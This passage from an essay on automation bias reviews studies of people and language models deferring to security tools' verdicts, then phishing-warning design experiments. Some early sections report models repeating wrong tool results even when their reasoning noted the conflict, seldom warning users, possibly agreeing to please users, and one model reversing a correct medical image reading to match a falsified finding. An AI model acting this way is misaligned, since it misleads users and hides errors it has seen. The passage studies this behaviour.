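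In some of these cases, the models did look but still gave the wrong answer. When two of the models gave a wrong calculation as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and contained the correct value at least 64% of the time. This resembles the strong form of automation bias. Across the search and calculation tasks, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong result.

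Models can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they worked with an unreliable partner and could pay to test its work. The researchers specified every cost and probability, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. In 32 scenarios a test was not worth its price, but six of the seven models often bought one anyway. More than half of these unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios. One likely reason these results differ from the code audits is that the scenarios listed testing as an option, whereas the auditors had to decide for themselves that an assurance needed checking.

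Models also differ in the direction a tool's verdict moves them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code "safe" or "vulnerable", without giving a reason. The labels changed how readily most models flagged code, and detections and false alarms rose or fell together by nearly the same amount. The "safe" label had the larger effect on some models, and the "vulnerable" label on others. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when the label was "vulnerable".

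These results do not necessarily contradict Liu and Gao's. A bare "vulnerable" label gives a model nothing specific to look for, so it can lead the model to treat everything as more suspect. An alarm about a particular check gives the model a specific place to look, where it may find that the alarm is wrong.

### An asymmetry without fatigue

The order of the emails and the stated accuracy of the verdicts may explain some of the analysts' deference to false "safe" verdicts in the Microsoft trial. Neither explanation applies to Liu and Gao's models. Each audit was a separate task, so fatigue, boredom or a run of harmless code could not affect a model's judgment. The prompt also described the whole analysis as exact for the function's code, with no suggestion that assurances were more reliable than alarms.

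The asymmetry can therefore arise without fatigue, and without trust built up through experience, since the models had no history with the analyser. The models and the analysts received claims of the same form, in which only an alarm names something to look for. Liu and Gao propose that this difference explains the asymmetry, because the models' answers often restated an assurance as fact and moved on to other operations. The explanation is plausible for people too, and it suggests that a well-rested analyst might still skip the same checks. But fatigue may still have contributed to the analysts' errors, since people's errors can have causes that models' errors lack.

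Models can also defer for reasons that don't apply to people. Liu and Gao suggest that developers may have trained models to agree with users, which could make them accept statements that shorten the task. The prompt, which gave the model the role of a security auditor, may also have made alarms more prominent than assurances.

Another study gives reason for caution about using models as evidence about people. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined 32 cognitive biases in language models by training two models on each other's instruction data. The patterns of bias depended more on a model's original training, mostly on large collections of text, than on the later instruction data. The study used small, older models, but its finding means that an auditor may be reproducing habits recorded in human writing about code. If programmers often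 complain about false alarms and seldom write about false assurances, a model could learn to question false alarms and repeat false assurances. Its behaviour would then copy the human asymmetry and reveal little about what causes that asymmetry.

### What "trust" means for a model

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and none of these experiments measured an attitude in a model. When researchers write that a model trusts a tool, they usually mean a pattern in its outputs. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) explicitly uses the word this way and makes no claim about the models' internal beliefs. In Chen's survival game, models paid a coin to check a teammate's work and could die if they relied on a wrong answer. Chen counted a model as trusting if it checked less than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. With a reliable teammate, four of six models cut their checking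 by roughly 60% to 85%, then checked more again after failures.

This definition equates trust with reduced scrutiny, so the experiment cannot separate the two, but it does show that these models changed their checking in response to a partner's record. *Position* (2026), a paper on human terms in AI safety research, argues that a word such as "deception" can imply motives that the evidence does not support. "Trust" carries a similar risk because a reader may take it to mean that the model has formed an opinion of the tool.

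A single level of trust would poorly summarize how models respond to different sources. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a pilot study, gave four Claude models false findings after they had answered a question about a medical image. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a tool, and in ten of 13 when it appeared as text attributed to a radiologist. In Yang and colleagues' calculation task, six models deferred more to the tool, adopting 40.2% of its wrong results but only 1.8% when the same results appeared as information from the user. Both studies changed more than the source between conditions, so neither isolates the source's effect.

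Roy and colleagues also describe a case that resembles the life-support experiments, where some students reported readings that fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The strongest model first wrote that the diaphragm in a chest image had its normal domed shape. After reading the false finding attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the dome was lost and that the image was consistent with the radiologist's finding. The model could still refer to the image when it wrote the second description, whereas the students' readings were no longer on the screen.

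## How should an advisory security tool be designed?

How a tool should change depends on why people follow its wrong verdicts. A clerk who believes the mail filter catches every fraud needs better information about the filter, while one who never looks at the bank details needs a check that is quicker to do or harder to skip. If checking the details would reveal nothing, neither change helps, and the tool may as well make the decision itself.

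### Correcting trust

Feedback on outcomes is the design feature with the best evidence. It brought people's trust closer in line with a phishing detector's record, whereas stating a percentage alone did not make people more accurate. An office can easily provide some of this feedback by having the IT team tell a clerk who reports a flagged invoice whether it was fraudulent or genuine.

The clerk would learn only about flags from those replies, because people rarely report a fraudulent email that looked fine to them. To correct this, the team would have to check a sample of cleared mail for missed fraud and tell staff what it found. This advice is an inference, since people in the feedback experiments were told the right answer for every email.

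A tool should also state separately how often its alarms and its all-clears are right. Calling the filter in the first example of 1,000 emails "95% accurate" would hide that only 27% of its flags are right. This recommendation is based on arithmetic. Bono's study did not test it, because he gave his analysts both figures and no group received a combined one.

Many people may not read reliability figures in a banner. In *Checking, nudging or scoring?*, Zheng and Becker (2023) watched 27 university staff work through simulated inboxes while thinking aloud. One inbox had a banner with a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the researchers hoped that a score of around 0.60 would remind people that the warning could be wrong. Most participants did not read past the first line, "Are you sure you can trust this e-mail?" A monthly summary for staff is probably a better place for reliability figures.

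### Moving the warning to the link

*Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* tested whether a warning works better beside a suspicious link than above the email. The 701 participants thought they were checking whether the links in ten emails worked, but three of the emails were phishing. The warnings showed the link's true address. In some versions, the researchers disabled the original link, so people could continue only by clicking the address in the warning.

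| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Banner above the email | 44% |
| Beside the link | 34% |
| Beside the link, appears on hovering | 30% |
| Beside the link, original link disabled | 16% |
| Appears on hovering, original link disabled | 9% |

A full-page browser warning after the click also did well, at 12%, but participants may have needed only the warning to decide whether the link "worked".

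People who saw the banner hovered over more of the phishing links, and for longer, than people who saw a warning beside the link, yet they clicked more of them. They seem to have searched the email for the link the banner referred to. Placing the warning at the link removes that search. As people with link warnings saw more of them, they spent less time hovering over phishing links and clicked fewer. The researchers think these people had begun to rely on the warnings. A warning can therefore protect people while reducing their scrutiny, which becomes a problem when the tool is wrong.

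That experiment contained no false alarms. Petelka, Berens and colleagues, in *Restricting the Link*, included one when they tested 1,320 people on 15 emails, three of them phishing. All their warnings appeared at the link. Some disabled the original link, some blocked clicking for two to five seconds, and some did both. People who saw no warning clicked 87.5% of the phishing links. If the groups were equal in size, the published averages imply these rates for people who saw one:

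| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original link works | 59% | 47% |
| Original link disabled | 43% | 38% |

(The paper also gives 42.1% for the plain warning, which conflicts with its other averages.) The length of the delay made no clear difference.

Responses to the false alarm suggest that these restrictions mostly made people stop and did little to help them judge the link. With the original link disabled, 32.8% continued to the genuine site and 38.5% to the phishing sites. With a delay, the figures were 41.4% and 42.2%. If the restrictions had helped people judge the links, more of them should have continued to the genuine site. The comparison is imperfect because the false alarm always followed the three correct warnings, and people clicked less as they saw more warnings.

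Measures of scrutiny also changed little. The delay raised the average time spent hovering over a phishing link from 1.8 to 2.1 seconds, and people may have spent some of that time waiting. Disabling the link prevented more clicks but had no clear effect on hovering. People clicked 41.0% of the phishing links with random letters as the address, not much less than the 44.5% for addresses that contained the brand's name. Many people who continued had probably not used the address to decide, although 59% of participants reported clicking because they felt safe in a research study.

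Stopping people may be enough when a false alarm does little harm. A clerk who abandons a genuine link can usually reach the supplier's site another way.

### Making people work out where a link leads

A stricter design requires users to give an answer that depends on the evidence. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) had people pick the website's domain from a list, highlight it in the address, or retype it before the link would open. If the answer did not match the real domain, a message pointed out the difference. Someone who types "paypal.com" for a link to "paypai.com" learns of the substitution even if they hadn't noticed it themselves.

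The study had 2,673 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan, who played an employee managing an inbox. Two comparison groups also had to deal with the address after clicking. One saw a page that displayed it and asked for confirmation, and the other dragged pieces of it back into place. These are the American results:

| After clicking a link | Visited phishing site | Visited genuine site | Difference |
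|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.5% | 90.6% | 16 points |
| Confirmation page | 57.2% | 87.9% | 31 points |
| Dragging pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% | 28 points |
| Inspection task | 35.0% | 82.1% | 47 points |

The last column roughly measures how well people told the two kinds of site apart, and it is the best argument for using the tasks. Dragging the pieces made people handle the address without having to judge it, and it helped no more than the confirmation page. In the life-support experiments, too, handling the evidence was not enough. Retyping worked best against misspelt domains, where visits fell from 79% to 17%.

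The tasks took 7 to 10 seconds each. They also made people more suspicious of genuine emails with links. People given the tasks reported 16.9% of these emails, compared with 8.6% in the group with nothing extra. Lain and colleagues say the increase was not statistically significant, but a gap that large between groups of 816 and 248 people is hard to attribute to chance.

Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on where the task appears. Suppose all 1,000 emails in the first example contain a link and the American rates apply. A task on every link would prevent about eight visits to phishing sites, cause about 80 extra reports of genuine emails, and take more than two hours. A task on only the 67 flagged emails would prevent about seven visits, cause about four extra reports, and take nine minutes. Lain and colleagues likewise recommend using the tasks sparingly.

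The benefit was smaller in Japan, where 57.1% of phishing emails succeeded with the tasks and 60.7% with the confirmation page, perhaps because participants were less used to reading addresses in the Latin alphabet. The tasks also did not lead people to question a suspicious link in an email from a real colleague. This would help attackers who take over a colleague's account.

### How people get used to friction

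People can start clicking through a step that was meant to interrupt them. Lain and colleagues tested for this in a follow-up with 500 people and 25 emails each. Phishing succeeded 48.8% of the time with the tasks and 83.3% without them, so the benefit lasted through a session of up to 30 minutes, though months of use could be different. On genuine links, people made a mistake in about 30% of the highlighting tasks and 19% of the retyping tasks, and then continued about nine times in ten. They may learn that the mismatch message usually reflects their own mistake, and override it when the link is malicious.

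People can also mistake friction meant as a warning for a sign of safety. Two participants in the experiment by Petelka and colleagues thought that the tool was checking the link during the delay and that the link was safe once it worked.

In *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn had 18 people think aloud about mock-ups of a fake LinkedIn login page and a phishing email. When participants had to click "Enable Login" before entering a password, some said they would read the warning properly or contact the IT department. Others found the step irritating or patronising, and one worried that clicking it would make her solely responsible for any fraud.

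A warning close to the login field was easier to notice, but two participants suspected it was part of the scam. Another thought LinkedIn had provided it and felt safer on the fake page. Participants had no such doubts about a warning that overlapped the browser's toolbar, though one described that corner as a "white noise zone" that he would ignore. A warning beside the link in an email distracted one participant from the sender's obviously wrong address.

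Participants also disagreed about when a warning should appear. Some who dismissed a warning in the inbox took it seriously at the login page, where they understood what they could lose. Others preferred the earlier warning because it felt safer. The inbox warning also made a few people uneasy that a browser extension could read their email. All of these participants knew the study was about phishing, so their comments show how people can interpret a design but not how often they would act on a warning.

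### A check that people have to open

Another inbox in Zheng and Becker's study had a "check" button that worked on any email. Fifteen of the 27 participants did not use it until the researcher asked whether they had noticed anything new. Early versions explained the links and the sender's details, which participants found confusing. The final version listed earlier emails from the same address. People liked this, and some already searched their inboxes for the same information.

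Nine participants found the suspicion score most useful, seven chose the button, and four chose both. The study did not measure whether either tool helped people detect phishing. An email history could also wrongly reassure people if an attacker has taken over a supplier's account. Still, if more than half of users overlook a button, it seems sensible to show the history automatically on doubtful emails. This is an inference, and people may learn to skip the history too.

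### Answering before seeing the verdict

A tool can also hold back its verdict until the person has thought about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions of this idea on 199 people, who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered first and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others received the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

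| Correct ingredient chosen | All questions | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion held back | 57% | 27% |

Holding back the suggestion more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. The improvement was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

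Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, holding back the suggestion helps only when the AI is wrong at least a fifth of the time, unless some errors matter more than others. Most all-clears from a mail filter are wrong far less often than that.

Answering before seeing the tool's verdict does not stop people from abandoning a correct judgement when the verdict is persuasive, either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with text messages, most people who had correctly suspected a phishing message dropped the suspicion after reading the AI's explanation. Answering first probably suits analysts with a few serious cases better than clerks with many messages to check, but neither experiment tested this.

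### When people add little to the verdict

Some decisions may not need a person. People were nearly useless as a second check on Anthropic's classifier, but analysts in the Microsoft trial caught about half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Before a team lets the tool decide alone, it should measure how often people catch the tool's mistakes for each type of verdict.

If the tool then closes items by itself, as under Microsoft's resolve-benign protocol, people no longer see its misses. Analysts can find some of them by inspecting a random sample of closed items without seeing the verdicts. The sample has to be large because only about 0.2% of the cleared emails in the first example are phishing. A sample of 300 would more often than not contain none, and the team would need about 1,400 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If that is too many, it could sample more heavily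 from emails about payments and passwords. The argument for these audits is based on this arithmetic, not on a trial.

### Measuring the problem in a deployed tool

Overall agreement with the tool is a poor measure of whether a design works. The filter in the first example misses two phishing emails in 1,000. If a new design led the clerk to catch one of them, agreement would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy can be just as uninformative, as with the 56% and 57% in the meal experiment.

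People may be more satisfied with a design that helps them less. When the AI in that experiment was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Lain and colleagues' study, participants caught the most misspelt domains when retyping, but they also found it the most annoying task. Annoyance still matters because people may switch off a tool they dislike.

Planted errors are more informative if the team counts misses and false alarms separately. With 100 planted misses, an acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The planted attacks must be harmless, and the planted false alarms must not hold up real payments. The team should also count deletions, because most of Zheng and Becker's participants deleted suspicious emails instead of marking them as junk. A tool that counts only reports will underestimate how many suspicious emails people notice.

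A log of the evidence each person opened before deciding helps explain errors, and a short question right afterwards can help show whether the person took that evidence in. Someone who opened nothing may have trusted the tool or wanted to save effort. To separate these causes, the team could give a random half of its staff an easier way to check and the other half feedback on the tool's misses, then see which group opens more evidence. Time spent on flagged and cleared items is also useful to record, but a fast decision can reflect skill as well as neglect.

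All of these measures need a comparison with judgments people make without a verdict. In an analyst's console, the tool could hide its verdict on a random 5% of alerts. An analyst with 200 alerts a day would then judge ten of them unaided, and those judgments would also provide a small audit of the tool. This is harder in a mail client, because people may take a missing banner as an all-clear. The comparison group would need to see a notice such as "not yet scanned", and the comparison would have to use only simulated messages so that nobody loses a warning about a real attack.

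### A banner for an uncertain email

Suppose a mail filter is unsure about an invoice from a new supplier. The email has a "View invoice" button, and the filter adds a banner at the top that reads "This message seems suspicious". A better warning would sit beside the button and read: "This link might be dangerous. It opens acme-billing.example. You have no earlier emails from this sender." The wording probably matters less than the position. Petelka and colleagues tested different wordings on 485 people and found no significant difference in how likely they said they were to click. They chose "dangerous" and "link" partly because "dangerous" led the most people to think of phishing or stolen information.

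| Part of the design | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Beside the button | Tested with 701 people |
| Original button | Does not work; the address in the warning does | Tested in two experiments |
| Delay | None | Tested, but a delay added little once the link was disabled |
| Sender's history | Visible without a click | Inference from the neglected "check" button |
| Retyping the domain | Only for links to login or payment pages | Task tested; this restriction is an inference |
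| Appearance | Overlaps the mail program's own frame, which an email cannot imitate | Inference from interviews with 18 people |
| Unflagged emails | No "safe" label | Tested on breast X-rays, not on email |
| Reliability | Monthly note on right and wrong flags, and on misses found in audits | Feedback tested; monthly notes are an inference |

This warning would not help with an invoice that gives new bank details but has no link. In that case, the client would need to prompt the clerk to call a number already on file.

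To test the design, an office with 400 staff could give half of them the new warning and leave the others with the old banner. Over three months, each person would receive a simulated phishing email with a warning, a genuine email with a planted false alarm, and a simulated phishing email with no warning. These are two hypothetical outcomes:

| | Old banner | New warning, outcome A | New warning, outcome B |
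|---|---|---|---|
| Continued to the simulated phishing site | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Continued to the genuine site | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Caught the unflagged phishing email | 40% | 25% | 40% |

In outcome A, people obey the warning whether or not it is right, and they have become less careful when there is none. In outcome B, they use the warning to inspect the link and remain as careful with other emails. A manager who counted only clicks on flagged phishing links would think both outcomes equally good. With 200 people in each group, the test would usually detect a drop from 40% to 25%. After outcome A, the office might still keep the warning if it flags most of the phishing emails they receive, but the office would need another protection against the rest, such as requiring a call before any payment to a new account.
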